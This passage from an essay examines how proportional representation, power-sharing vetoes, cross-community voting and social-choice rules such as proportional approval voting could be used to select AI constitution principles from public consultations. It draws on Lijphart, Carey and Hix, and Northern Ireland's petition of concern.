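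Lijphart accepts that joint power is harder to legislate than divided power, but argues that proportional representation and parliamentary government together strongly encourage joint power. Almost all the countries on his map that have both are on the consensus side. Exceptions include Malta, which has an almost pure two-party system despite proportional elections, and India and Mauritius, which have many parties despite plurality elections. He also suspects that the institutions of consensus democracy may not thrive without a culture that favours compromise, though he thinks the institutions can help to create one.

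The designer of a consultation has more control over outputs in one respect than the designer of an electoral system. Nobody can legislate a given degree of proportionality, because lawmakers cannot foresee how parties and voters will respond to an electoral law. A consultation's selection rule applies to statements and votes that already exist, so its designer can require, for example, the list that leaves the fewest participants unrepresented, and a computer can check whether the chosen list meets that requirement. This advantage would shrink if participants knew the rule and voted tactically.

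Ganghof also objects that Lijphart mixes institutions, such as proportional representation, with behaviour, such as politicians choosing to form a broad coalition. Bernauer and Vatter respond to this and the other criticisms with a new statistical model that replaces Lijphart's two dimensions with four kinds of "power diffusion": proportional, decentral, presidential and direct. The model allows for some features causing others, such as a presidential system affecting the type of cabinet, and for some being better indicators than others. It leaves out interest groups and central banks, the two features that Taagepera found hardest to connect logically with the rest.

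The results for 1990 to 2022 were much the same as those in the researchers' earlier analysis of 1990 to 2015. This is good evidence that their measurements are stable over time. It is weaker evidence that democracies really differ in four ways, because the researchers built four dimensions into the model instead of letting the data determine the number. They describe their revisions as fairly close to Lijphart's work, especially in theory, and acknowledge that the theoretical criticism deserves serious attention.

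Bernauer and Vatter include direct democracy, meaning referendums and citizens' initiatives, which none of Lijphart's ten features covers. This addition is particularly relevant to AI principles because participants in a consultation vote on the statements themselves, as citizens do in a referendum, without electing anyone to decide for them. Bernauer and Vatter quote the political scientist Manfred Schmidt, who warns that such votes can be especially sharp weapons for majorities.

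The criticism therefore applies less to the individual institutions than to the dimensions. A designer can decide how approvals turn into places on the list, whether any group or outside body can block a statement, and whether anyone negotiates, without knowing how consensual the result is overall. Negotiation is the hardest of these to provide. Bernauer and Vatter assume, without measuring it, that institutions that spread power affect the outcome by encouraging politicians to argue with and persuade one another. A selection rule cannot have that effect on participants who have finished voting, so a developer who wants it would have to arrange discussion before the vote or bargaining afterwards.

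## Proportional representation and selection by quota

Proportional representation is the easiest feature of consensus democracy to copy in a consultation, because it is just a way of turning votes into places. Many people also find it fair. *The Electoral Sweet Spot* (Carey and Hix, 2011) quotes Lijphart's early remark that proportionality is "virtually synonymous with electoral justice". About two-thirds of the world's democratic legislators won their seats under some form of proportional representation, according to the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government.

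### Quotas, districts and thresholds

Proportional systems start from the idea that a certain number of supporters should be enough to earn a seat. This number, called the quota, is the number of voters divided by the number of seats. With 100 voters and five seats, the quota is 20, so a party with 40 supporters earns two seats.

Votes seldom divide so evenly, so each country needs a formula for handling the remainders. The D'Hondt method awards seats one at a time. It divides each party's votes by one more than the number of seats the party already has, and the next seat goes to the party with the highest result. A party with 60 votes competes for its first seat with 60, for its second with 30 and for its third with 20. The survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) explains that the Belgian law professor Victor D'Hondt developed the method independently of Jefferson,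 who had earlier proposed a largely similar one, and that Americans name it after Jefferson.

District magnitude is the number of seats in a district. The fewer seats a district has, the larger a quota is as a share of the vote. Israel elects all 120 members of its parliament from one national district, where a quota is less than 1% of the vote. Chile elects 155 members from 28 districts with three to eight seats each, so a quota is between an eighth and a third of a district's vote.

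Many countries also set a legal threshold, the minimum share of the vote a party needs to win seats. This keeps out very small or extreme parties. Germany's threshold is 5%, while Israel's has varied between 1% and 3.25%, according to the Center for Effective Government.

### Gallagher's index

The political scientist Michael Gallagher devised the standard measure of how far an election departs from proportionality. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is party *i*'s percentage of the votes and *s<sub>i</sub>* its percentage of the seats, the index is

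√( ½ × Σ (*v<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*)² )

where Σ means adding up the results for all parties. Zero means that every party's share of seats equals its share of votes. Because of the squaring, one large discrepancy counts for more than several small ones.

The index can also be applied to the example with 60 participants in group A and 40 in group B by treating each group as a party. Total-approval selection gives A all five places, so A's share is 40 percentage points too high and B's is 40 too low. The index is √(½ × (40² + 40²)), or 40. A list of three A statements and two B statements scores 0.

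Carey and Hix studied 609 elections in 81 countries between 1945 and 2006, and none scored as high as 40. The highest score was 34.5. Parties do sometimes win every seat, though. In Barbados, one of Lijphart's models of majoritarian democracy, a single party took all 30 seats in both 2018 and 2022. The index was 24.86 and then 28.92, according to Gallagher's *Election indices* (Trinity College Dublin). These scores are below 40 because the losers had a smaller share of the votes than group B has of the members. Denmark, which uses proportional representation, scored 1.13 in 2022.

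### What proportional elections change

In the 1950s the French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that plurality elections in single-member districts tend to produce two large parties, whereas proportional representation allows more. His mechanical explanation was that small parties come second or third almost everywhere and so win few seats. His psychological explanation was that voters notice this and stop voting for them, and politicians stop founding new ones.

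New Zealand replaced first past the post in 1996 with a mixed-member proportional system, in which people vote for both a local member and a party, and the party votes determine each party's overall share of seats. The ACE Project reports that disproportionality averaged 11% over the 17 elections from 1946 to 1993 and 3% over the first three under the new system. From 1935 to 1993, either Labour or National won a majority of seats at every election. In the first three elections after the change, the largest party won 44, 49 and 52 of the 120 seats.

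One party can still win a majority, as Labour did in 2020. But after the 2023 election three parties shared the cabinet, with 14 ministers from National and three each from ACT and New Zealand First, according to CSES (2025), an international election study. Te Ara's *Seats in the House of Representatives, 1996–2023* describes how smaller parties have also taken ministerial posts outside the cabinet under agreements with the government.

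Researchers studying a single country's reform can't separate the effect of the electoral system from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. Carey and Hix compared elections in many countries, grouping the elections by the number of seats in the median district.

| Seats in the median district | Average disproportionality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 |
| 4 to 6 | 5.3 |
| 7 to 10 | 4.6 |
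| 11 to 20 | 3.5 |
| More than 20 | 3.0 |

Going from one seat per district to between four and six achieves about three-quarters of the improvement in the table, probably because six seats are enough for parties with around 10% of the vote to win one, and most people vote for parties at least that large. The number of parties in government rises more steadily with district magnitude. Small multi-member districts therefore seem to offer most of the benefit of proportional representation with less of what Carey and Hix consider its drawback, unwieldy coalition governments that voters find hard to hold responsible. They put the best range at three to eight seats, although summaries such as Protect Democracy's *The “goldilocks zone” of political parties* give four to eight.

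The evidence that higher district magnitude reduces disproportionality is stronger than the evidence that it increases the number of parties in government. Carey and Hix's finding about disproportionality holds when they look only at changes within countries, but in the same test magnitude has no measurable effect on the number of parties in government. *The Electoral Sweet Spot in the Lab* (Labbé St-Vincent, Blais and Pilet, 2016) reports laboratory elections in Brussels and Montreal in which moderate magnitudes made a good result on both proportionality and party numbers only slightly more likely.

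### Justified representation

When each vote belongs to one party, a party's fair share of seats is easy to determine. People in a consultation can approve statements from every side, so proportionality needs a definition that does not depend on first sorting participants into parties.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposes a quota-based criterion. With *n* participants and *k* places on the list, the quota is *n*/*k*. A list provides justified representation if, whenever a group of at least *n*/*k* participants all approve the same statement, at least one of them approves something on the list. This protects every such group, including any that no organiser or software has noticed. The paper proves that such a list exists for any set of votes.

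The quota in the example is 20. Total-approval selection fails the test because the 40 members of B agree on five statements and none of those statements is selected. A list of the five shared statements also fails, although they have support in both groups, because the 27 members of A who dislike them are more than a quota and all approve the A statements. The 18 members of B who dislike the shared statements are fewer than a quota, so they do not make the list fail.

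Justified representation is a weak requirement. Hafid and colleagues point out that two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy it on a list of seven, and the other five places can go to anything. In the example, a list of four A statements and one B statement also satisfies the requirement, because everyone in B approves one of the five. B still gets only a fifth of the list, though it makes up two-fifths of the participants.

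Extended justified representation addresses this by giving larger groups stronger guarantees. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) gives the exact condition. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to *k*, if at least ℓ × *n*/*k* participants all approve the same ℓ statements, then at least one of them must approve ℓ or more statements on the list. B has two quotas of participants, so someone in B must approve at least two of the selected statements. A list of four A statements and one B statement no longer passes, but a list of three A statements and two B statements does.

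The extended condition only has to hold for "at least one of those participants", so a list can satisfy it even if some members of the group approve nothing on it. For example, three A statements and two shared statements satisfy the condition because 22 members of B approve both shared statements, but the other 18 members approve nothing on the list.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different refinement, balanced justified representation. Each participant is assigned to one statement on the list, with the same number of people per statement, up to rounding. The list passes if people can be assigned so that no quota-sized group agrees on a statement while all its members are assigned to ones they do not approve. When participants give ratings, the condition applies at every rating level. The list with four A statements fails because those statements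 need 80 people and A has only 60, so at least 20 members of B, a full quota, would be assigned to statements they reject.

Of the 21 possible lists in the example, 14 provide justified representation. Nine lists, those with one to three A statements and at most two B statements, provide both extended justified representation and balanced justified representation. These two stronger conditions coincide here only because the example is so simple. Fish and colleagues show that in general neither implies the other.

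### Proportional approval voting

These conditions rule out bad lists but don't choose among the rest. Proportional approval voting chooses one by scoring each list. For each participant, the first statement they approve on a list adds 1 to its score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The list with the highest total wins.

| List | Score from group A | Score from group B | Total | Unrepresented participants |
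|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 2 B | 110 | 60 | 170 | 0 |
| 3 A, 1 B, 1 shared | 118.25 | 51 | 169.25 | 0 |
| 2 A, 2 B, 1 shared | 101 | 67.33 | 168.33 | 0 |
| 5 A | 137 | 0 | 137 | 40 |
| 5 shared | 75.35 | 50.23 | 125.58 | 45 |

Each of A's 60 members adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 to the winning list's score, and each of B's 40 members adds 1 + 1/2. Everyone approves at least one item on the list, and each group's share of places is proportional to its size.

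The fractions reproduce the D'Hondt method. When A already has two statements, a third adds 1/3 for each of its 60 members, or 20 points, the same figure with which a party of 60 voters competes for its third seat. The five winning D'Hondt figures are 60, 40, 30, 20 and 20, which total 170. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) proves that no other rule that scores a list by adding up voters' scores always agrees with D'Hondt when voters divide neatly into parties. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (Brill, Laslier and Skowron, 2016) matches several other committee rules to seat formulas in the same way.

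Other weights produce very different rules. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) explains that weights of 1, 1, 1 and so on give total-approval selection, while weights of 1, 0, 0 and so on give the Chamberlin–Courant rule. That rule counts only whether a participant approves anything on the list, so it leaves the fewest people unrepresented. In the example, ten lists tie under this rule, including one with four B statements and one A statement, so a list can represent everyone without being proportional.

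Aziz and colleagues proved that proportional approval voting always provides extended justified representation, but it can require too much computation. A computer can easily compare 21 lists, but there are astronomically many ways to choose 95 statements from the 275 that Anthropic and CIP had after moderation. A common shortcut is to add one statement at a time, always the one that raises the total most. In the example, this method picks an A statement, a B statement and another A statement. It then picks a shared statement, which adds 22 points while any other would add 20, and finally a third A statement. The resulting list is second-best, with 169.25 points, but Aziz and colleagues found that the shortcut can violate even basic justified representation.

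The narrow margin also shows that the rule does not penalize common ground. If one more person in each group had approved the shared statements, the top two lists would have tied. *Approval-Based Apportionment* (2019) describes a benefit of letting people approve several parties: the ballots can reveal an option that rival blocs both like and would both gain from. Proportional approval voting includes such an option when it has enough support, but does not give it priority.

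### The length of the list

The counterpart of district magnitude is the number of places on the list. A consultation is a single district, so a longer list means a smaller quota. In the example, proportional approval voting gives these results for lists of different lengths:

| Places | Quota | Selected statements | Unrepresented participants | Disproportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 A | 40 | 40 |
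| 2 | 50 | 1 A, 1 B | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 2 A, 1 B | 0 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 A, 1 B, 1 shared | 0 | Unclear |
| 5 | 20 | 3 A, 2 B | 0 | 0 |

As in the elections Carey and Hix studied, the first few places on the list bring most of the gain. With more than two opinion groups, the list would have to be longer to include a statement for every group, but large groups would still get their first statements early.

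Disproportionality is unclear for four places because Gallagher's index can be calculated only when every seat belongs to a party, and a shared statement belongs to neither group. If each shared statement were divided between A and B according to their approvals, which split 60 to 40, the list of five shared statements would score a perfect 0 while leaving 45 people unrepresented. For lists like that, the number of unrepresented participants is more informative than the index.

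The D'Hondt method also assumes that a party never runs out of candidates. If the list had ten places, group A's size would entitle it to six, but it has only five statements of its own. A party would nominate another candidate, but an opinion group cannot add a statement once submissions have closed. A moderator who merges two similar statements may also unintentionally deprive the group of a place.

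Duverger's argument applies only in part here. Small groups get nothing from a short list, just as small parties get nothing from small districts. But participants have little reason to abandon a statement that has no chance of winning, because approving it does not prevent them from approving others. The length of the list should therefore affect the number of opinion groups much less than district magnitude affects the number of parties.

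Carey and Hix's case for small districts depends on the need to form a government, so it does not apply to a list of AI principles. There are other reasons to keep the list short: people must read it, a model must learn it, and a longer list is more likely to contain conflicting principles.

At the other extreme, a very long list makes some of the guarantees almost trivial to meet. With about 1,000 participants and 95 places, as in the experiment by Anthropic and CIP, the quota is between 10 and 11 people. Almost everyone would approve at least one of 95 statements, so nearly any list would provide justified representation. The extended version would still give large groups substantial claims. It would also protect small ones. If 32 people all approved the same three statements, the list would have to include at least three statements that one of them approved, however objectionable everyone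 else found the three they shared. Countries use legal thresholds in this situation, and a developer might want one for the same reason.

### Writing statements for each part of the public

A selection rule can only choose from the statements it is given. Fish and colleagues avoid this limit with an approach they call generative social choice, in which a language model writes new statements. Unlike the Habermas Machine, which looks for one statement that a whole group can accept, this approach produces a set of statements, each for a different part of the public, and they may contradict one another.

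For 100 participants and five places, the model first looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. That statement joins the list, and the 20 people who would rate it highest drop out of the calculation. The process repeats with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement, the resulting list provides balanced justified representation, even compared with statements that nobody has written.

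Real models don't meet the assumptions behind this guarantee. Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was poor at finding like-minded people, so they used a separate clustering method for that and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the guarantee would still depend on how good they are.

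The August 2024 pilot was about abortion policy. Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents whose mix of genders and 2020 voting behaviour was similar to the country's. The participants answered open questions, summarised their position and rated five example statements. The system used these responses to write five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported its legality in cases of special hardship.

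A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written from the same answers with a single prompt. For each set, Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating people gave their assigned statement.

| Result for assigned statements | Generative social choice | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
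| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row comes from a partial test of balanced justified representation. It gives the number of people who all rated the same statement from the other set at or above some level, but rated their own assigned statement below it. A violation would take 20 such people, so both sets passed comfortably, though each was tested against only five alternatives.

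These are good results, but the single prompt did almost as well. Most of the success probably comes from having five well-written statements for a public whose views on abortion fall into a few familiar positions. The elaborate procedure improves the results slightly and provides a guarantee that would matter more on a topic where a model's output might leave out an unfamiliar minority. According to Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues also ran a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, a question closer to the subject of an AI constitution.

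The 84% figure reflects only how people rated the statement assigned to them, not the whole set. The average rating across all people and all ten statements was just 2.74, between "moderately" and "well". Fish and colleagues intend this, because they treat each statement as a complete viewpoint and assume that people want one statement that fits them closely rather than several that they partly like. Suppose that two people each rate a different statement 3 and the other person's statement 0, while both rate two blander statements 2. With two places to fill, balanced justified representation selects the two specific statements. Extended justified representation, adapted to ratings, adds up each person's ratings and prefers the bland pair, which gives each person 4 points instead of 3.

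Fish and colleagues have the better argument for a report on public opinion, since bland statements reveal little about what people think. But a model is supposed to follow every principle in an AI constitution, so each participant has a stake in all of them, including those that represent someone else. Proportional approval voting and the extended condition suit this task better because they take account of that stake, at least for the principles the participant approves.

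Boehmer and colleagues replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. In one test, they used comments from 41 people in a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and set a limit of 164 words. Each person in effect controlled four words, so a 20-word statement needed five supporters. This gives each view space in proportion to its support. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, justified representation allows a list that gives both the same space, while the balanced version reserves nine-tenths of the words for the majority. Word count may be a poor measure of influence in a constitution, though, because a short principle such as "never deceive users" could affect far more of a model's behaviour than a long one.

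Their system, PROSE, had a higher average score than four alternatives on the Bowling Green dataset and on each of three collections of drug reviews. On Bowling Green, it scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the best alternative scored 3.06. However, GPT-4o wrote the statements and, with a different prompt, estimated how much each person would like them. No participants rated the statements, so this is much weaker evidence than the abortion pilot, in which people did the rating.

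Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for high-stakes decisions. Participants would vote on the generated statements and the ones they had submitted, and the organisers would adopt the generated list only if no submitted statement revealed a violation of balanced justified representation. If one did, the organisers could repeat the process or select a list from the statements that people had voted on.

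## Power-sharing vetoes and agreement across groups

A proportional list gives every large enough group some of the places, but no group can block a statement. In the example with 60 participants in group A and 40 in group B, proportional approval voting selects three A statements, and the AI model would have to follow them even if B's members strongly objected. Some peace settlements in divided countries add vetoes to proportional representation for this reason. Group-informed consensus, the score that Polis gives each statement, appears to offer similar protection, because a statement scores low if one opinion group rejects it.

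### Lijphart's four-part model

Before he compared majoritarian and consensus democracies, Lijphart studied how countries such as the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland stayed stable despite deep social divisions. He called their system consociational democracy. It has four parts:

- Grand coalition: the leaders of all the main groups govern together.
- Mutual veto: each group can block decisions that threaten its vital interests.
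- Proportionality: groups receive seats, public jobs and public money roughly in line with their size.
- Group autonomy: each group runs its own affairs, such as its schools.

Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart (2019), in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, call consociationalism "a package, not a menu" and warn against using the term for power-sharing in general. By that standard, no selection rule is consociational. A rule can provide proportionality and perhaps a veto, but participants in a consultation have no leaders to form a coalition, and a single list of principles for a single model leaves no room for group autonomy. Nesr (2025), in *Consociationalism in Mid-Life Crisis*, quotes Lijphart's description of the system as "government by elite cartel", which is very different from a public vote on statements.

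Lijphart's case for the veto relies on the missing parts. *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (McCulloch, 2017) sets out Lijphart's three reasons for expecting minorities to use the veto rarely. A group that vetoes too often invites vetoes against its own proposals. Having the veto makes a group feel secure, which reduces its need to use it. And every group can see that constant vetoes would bring government to a halt. These reasons assume that the groups expect to keep governing together, but a participant who votes once on a list of statements has nothing to lose by rejecting everything from the other side.

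### Northern Ireland's cross-community votes

Northern Ireland has the best-documented vetoes of this kind. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended 30 years of conflict between unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, but others need cross-community support, which the Assembly measures in two ways.

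Parallel consent requires a majority of the unionists voting and a majority of the nationalists voting. This is a concurrent majority, meaning that a measure must win a majority within each recognised group. The alternative, a weighted majority, requires support from 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists.

Suppose that 40 unionists, 35 nationalists and 15 others vote on a bill, and that 16 unionists, 30 nationalists and 10 others support it. The bill fails parallel consent because most unionists oppose it. It passes the weighted majority test because 56 of the 90 members (62%) support it, including exactly 40% of the unionists. Under the weighted majority test, a measure can therefore pass when one side is divided, if the measure has broad support elsewhere. Members designated as "other" count towards the 60% but have no veto of their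 own.

In the Northern Ireland Assembly, some matters, including the budget and the election of the speaker, automatically require cross-community support. In October 2026 the three main unionist parties backed a motion to exclude the First Minister, Michelle O'Neill of the nationalist party Sinn Féin, from office for a year. Such a motion needs majorities of both unionists and nationalists, so unionists cannot remove her on their own (The Irish Times, *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O'Neill*, 2026).

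In the Northern Ireland Assembly, 30 members can sign a "petition of concern" to require cross-community support for a vote that doesn't already need it. They can do this on any subject and at any stage of a bill. The Assembly's *Petitions of Concern* describes this as a "true" veto because it can block a decision, while vetoes in some countries can only delay one.

### How politicians used the vetoes

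McCulloch counted the petitions in each period:

| Period | Petitions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2003 | 7 | Not given |
| 2007–2011 | 33 | 21 |
| 2011–2016 | 118 | 33 |

The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* has slightly lower figures for the last period, with 115 petitions on 31 bills and motions. Either way, the number of petitions rose much faster than the number of topics. Members can petition against each amendment separately, and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) did so 46 times on one welfare bill.

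The DUP could lodge a petition of concern on its own because it was the only party with more than 30 seats. It held 38 of the 108 seats after the 2011 election, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *additional info on petitions of concern*. Its members signed 86 of the 115 petitions that The Detail counted, 82 of them without help from another party. Sinn Féin members signed 29, as did members of the SDLP, the other main nationalist party. When the Assembly shrank to 90 seats and no party reached 30, the petition "faded considerably in significance", according to one speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021). The size of the largest party seems to explain the use of the veto at least as well as any change in the threats that either community faced.

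Some of the vetoes had little to do with protecting unionists or nationalists. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, and a DUP petition blocked it. The Assembly's standards commissioner complained that, of five members guilty of misconduct since 2012, petitions had saved three from any penalty. McCulloch nevertheless defends the procedure. She judged that about 70% of the petition topics in 2011–2016 concerned vital interests such as language, education and symbols, 12% were equality issues without an ethnic dimension, and 18% were questionable. She had to classify the topics herself because the parties seldom said which vital interest was at stake.

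She also cites a comparison with the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto and passed only eight more laws over the same period. The comparison is decent evidence against the claim of general deadlock, although it leaves out laws that politicians never proposed because they expected a veto.

One proposed remedy is to restrict vetoes to a fixed list of subjects, as Macedonia does with culture, language, education and a few others. McCulloch objects that the list may leave out a subject that later proves vital to a minority. She prefers to allow vetoes on any subject, but require signatures from more than one party and make the signatories explain what harm they fear.

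Reform has moved partly in this direction. In a 2020 deal, the parties promised to return the petition to its intended purpose, according to the UK government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. A 2022 law introduced a 14-day consideration period, but the Assembly was slow to update its own rules to match. In January 2026, the SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026) complained that the new standing orders still did not exist. A committee has since put forward four drafts, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*.

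The requirement for a second party has not made the veto much harder to use. In June 2026, four Ulster Unionist Party members gave the DUP the signatures it needed to block an increase in the age of criminal responsibility, according to HeadTopics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*. That autumn, unionist parties together defeated a bill on staffing in Irish-language schools, according to Republican News' *Unionist veto recalls the Orange state* (2026).

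Bosnia's constitution gives a similar veto to Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, but a court can overrule it. A majority of one people's delegates in the upper house can declare a proposal destructive of their vital interests. A committee then tries to mediate, and if it has not succeeded within five days, the Constitutional Court decides. McCulloch reports that the court ruled on nine such cases between 1996 and 2013. It found a threat to Bosniak interests in three and to Croat interests in one, and the other five claims failed. She suspects that having to justify a veto discourages frivolous ones. But Bosnia has other ways to block legislation, and she notes that politicians more often use one of them, the veto held by its two regional entities.

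In both countries the veto favours whichever side prefers the existing law, which is also McGann's objection to supermajorities. Same-sex marriage is a clear example, because a rule meant to protect two communities delayed a right for same-sex couples that a majority had voted to grant.

### Two scores for agreement across groups

Polis's score needs no petition and no judge. If *p<sub>g</sub>* is the estimated share of group *g* that agrees with a statement, then for *G* groups

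group-informed consensus = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>G</sub>*

The score ranges from 0, when nobody in some group agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group does. Max-min agreement uses the same approval rates but keeps only the lowest:

max-min agreement = the smallest of *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p<sub>G</sub>*

Neither score distinguishes people who objected to a statement from people who passed on it. Both scores rank the statements, and the organisers then fill the list starting with the highest-ranked.

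Under a concurrent majority, each statement instead passes or fails. The table shows how five hypothetical statements do on all these tests in a consultation with 60 people in group A and 40 in group B.

| Approval in A | Approval in B | Approval overall | Product | Minimum | Parallel consent | 60/40 weighted majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35% | 71% | 0.33 | 0.35 | Fails | Fails |
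| 35% | 95% | 59% | 0.33 | 0.35 | Fails | Fails |
| 75% | 45% | 63% | 0.34 | 0.45 | Fails | Passes |
| 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.30 | 0.55 | Passes | Fails |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

The statement with 95% approval in A and 35% in B scores higher on group-informed consensus than the one with 55% in each group, because strong approval in A makes up for weak approval in B. A true veto would not allow this, since almost two-thirds of B do not support the statement. Max-min agreement reverses the order because it uses only the lowest approval rate in any group, which approval in A cannot raise here. Max-min agreement is therefore closer to parallel consent.

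The product gives some extra weight to the less supportive group. If approval is 95% in group A and 35% in group B, an extra percentage point in B raises the score almost three times as much as one in A. But a group can reduce the score to zero only if none of its members approve, and in a real group of several hundred people, someone usually agrees with almost anything.

In the experiment by Anthropic and CIP, this weakness probably made no difference. Huang and colleagues report that the lowest-scoring statements they selected had a group-informed consensus of 0.723. There were two opinion groups, and no approval rate can exceed 100%, so every selected statement must have had an estimated approval of at least 72% in both groups, which is a stricter test than parallel consent. The cutoff was this high because participants agreed about so much (the median score across all statements was 0.70),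 and it would have been lower with a more divided public.

The scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement with 80% approval in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five. This makes a fixed threshold for the product hard to carry over from one consultation to another, though it doesn't change the order of statements within a consultation. Max-min agreement is 0.80 in both cases.

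In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used max-min agreement to develop guidelines for AI assistants. More than 1,500 people in the US took part in each of three runs, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Participants answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. GPT-4 turned the answers with the highest max-min agreement into draft clauses, which experts and a second group of participants then helped revise. In a final vote, the guidelines had 75 to 81% support overall and at least 70 to 75% in every demographic group, including supporters of each main party.

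These levels of support are impressive for divisive subjects, but they provide little evidence about max-min agreement itself. Konya and colleagues did not write a second set of guidelines under another rule for comparison, and the drafts went through two rounds of revision before the vote. Support in the least favourable demographic group was also only five or six points below the overall figure. When groups differ this little, ranking by the minimum and ranking by total approval tend to produce similar lists.

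### Equal weight for unequal groups

Neither formula includes the size of the groups, so reversing the first statement's approval rates, to 35% in A and 95% in B, leaves both scores unchanged. The number of people who approve, however, falls from 71 to 59.

Huang and colleagues' two groups had 708 and 386 participants, so one person's vote changed the approval rate in the smaller group 1.8 times as much as in the larger one. In a consultation with groups of 90 and 10 people, it would change the smaller group's rate nine times as much.

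Political scientists use the term parity for giving equal weight to groups of different sizes, as Belgium's cabinet does by having equal numbers of French and Dutch speakers. Vetoes normally follow parity, since a small group's veto is as strong as a large group's. Lijphart's model balances this with proportionality, so a small group gets a full veto but only a small share of the seats and jobs. A list that organisers select by either score has parity but lacks proportionality.

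That may be what a developer wants for rules that everyone has to live with. But a very small group can then decide the ranking, and a developer who finds this unacceptable needs a minimum group size or another way of drawing the groups.

### What the scores select in the example

The original example contains five A statements, five B statements and five shared statements that 55% of each group approves.

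| Kind of statement | Approval in A | Approval in B | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statements | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B statements | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Shared statements | 55% | 55% | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Both scores select the five shared statements, and parallel consent would accept the same five. The weighted majority would accept none of the statements, because the shared ones have only 55% approval overall and the others have no support in one of the groups.

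The list leaves 45 people unrepresented, five more than total-approval selection does, although it appears to succeed at agreement across groups. It fails justified representation because the 27 unrepresented people in group A are more than a quota.

The 27 have no protection because they are a minority within their own group. The other 33 members of A make up its 55% majority. A concurrent majority requirement applies majority rule within each group, so it also doesn't protect a unionist in Northern Ireland who disagrees with most other unionists.

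The result depends on the same 55 people approving every shared statement. A's 60 members give the five statements 165 approvals in total (33 per statement), and B's 40 members give them 110. If these approvals were instead spread evenly within each group, every member would approve two or three statements, so nobody would be unrepresented. If approvals were independent of one another, about two people in 100 would approve none of the five.

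Both scores would be the same in all of these cases. They rate one statement at a time, so they cannot show whether the same people approve of statement after statement on a list. In this respect they are closer to total-approval selection than to proportional approval voting, which gives less credit for a second statement that the same person approves.

If the list had ten places, the shared statements would fill five, and the remaining ten statements would tie at zero. Neither score could distinguish a statement with 60 approvals from one with 40, so the organisers would need a second rule to fill the other five places.

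### A veto in proportion to size

The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core in 1981. It lets any set of people form a coalition to block options, and larger coalitions can block more. It therefore avoids both fixed groups and equal veto power for groups of different sizes.

Chooi and colleagues illustrate the proportional veto with a coalition of 30% of participants. If all its members rank the same 70% of the alternatives above a statement, that statement cannot win. In a coalition of 10%, all the members would have to rank the same 90% above a statement, so they could block only statements they all rank near the bottom.

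More exactly, a coalition of *t* people out of *n* blocks an option if they all prefer the same set of other options to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − *t*/*n* of all the options. The core is the set of options that no coalition can block. With ten statements, 30 people out of 100 must all prefer the same eight to any statement they block, so they can block only the two that they all rank last. Groups of 60 and 40 could block five and three. Even if they blocked different statements, two would survive. At least one option always survives when the number of options is finite.

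A simple procedure finds such an option. It repeatedly draws a participant at random and removes the remaining statement that person likes least, until one statement is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that this works with high probability on a random sample of statements and people, up to a small margin of error. The sample size depends on the margin and the required probability, so a country of millions would need no larger a sample than a large town.

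The core selects a single option, so applying it to AI principles means treating each whole list as an option. The fifteen statements in the example can form 3,003 lists of five. Suppose participants prefer lists with more statements they approve of.

- Five A statements: B's 40 members can block this list because they all prefer any list with at least one B statement. Those make up 92% of the lists, and B needs more than 60%.
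- Five shared statements: the 27 excluded members of A can block this one, since 92% of lists contain an A statement and they need more than 73%.
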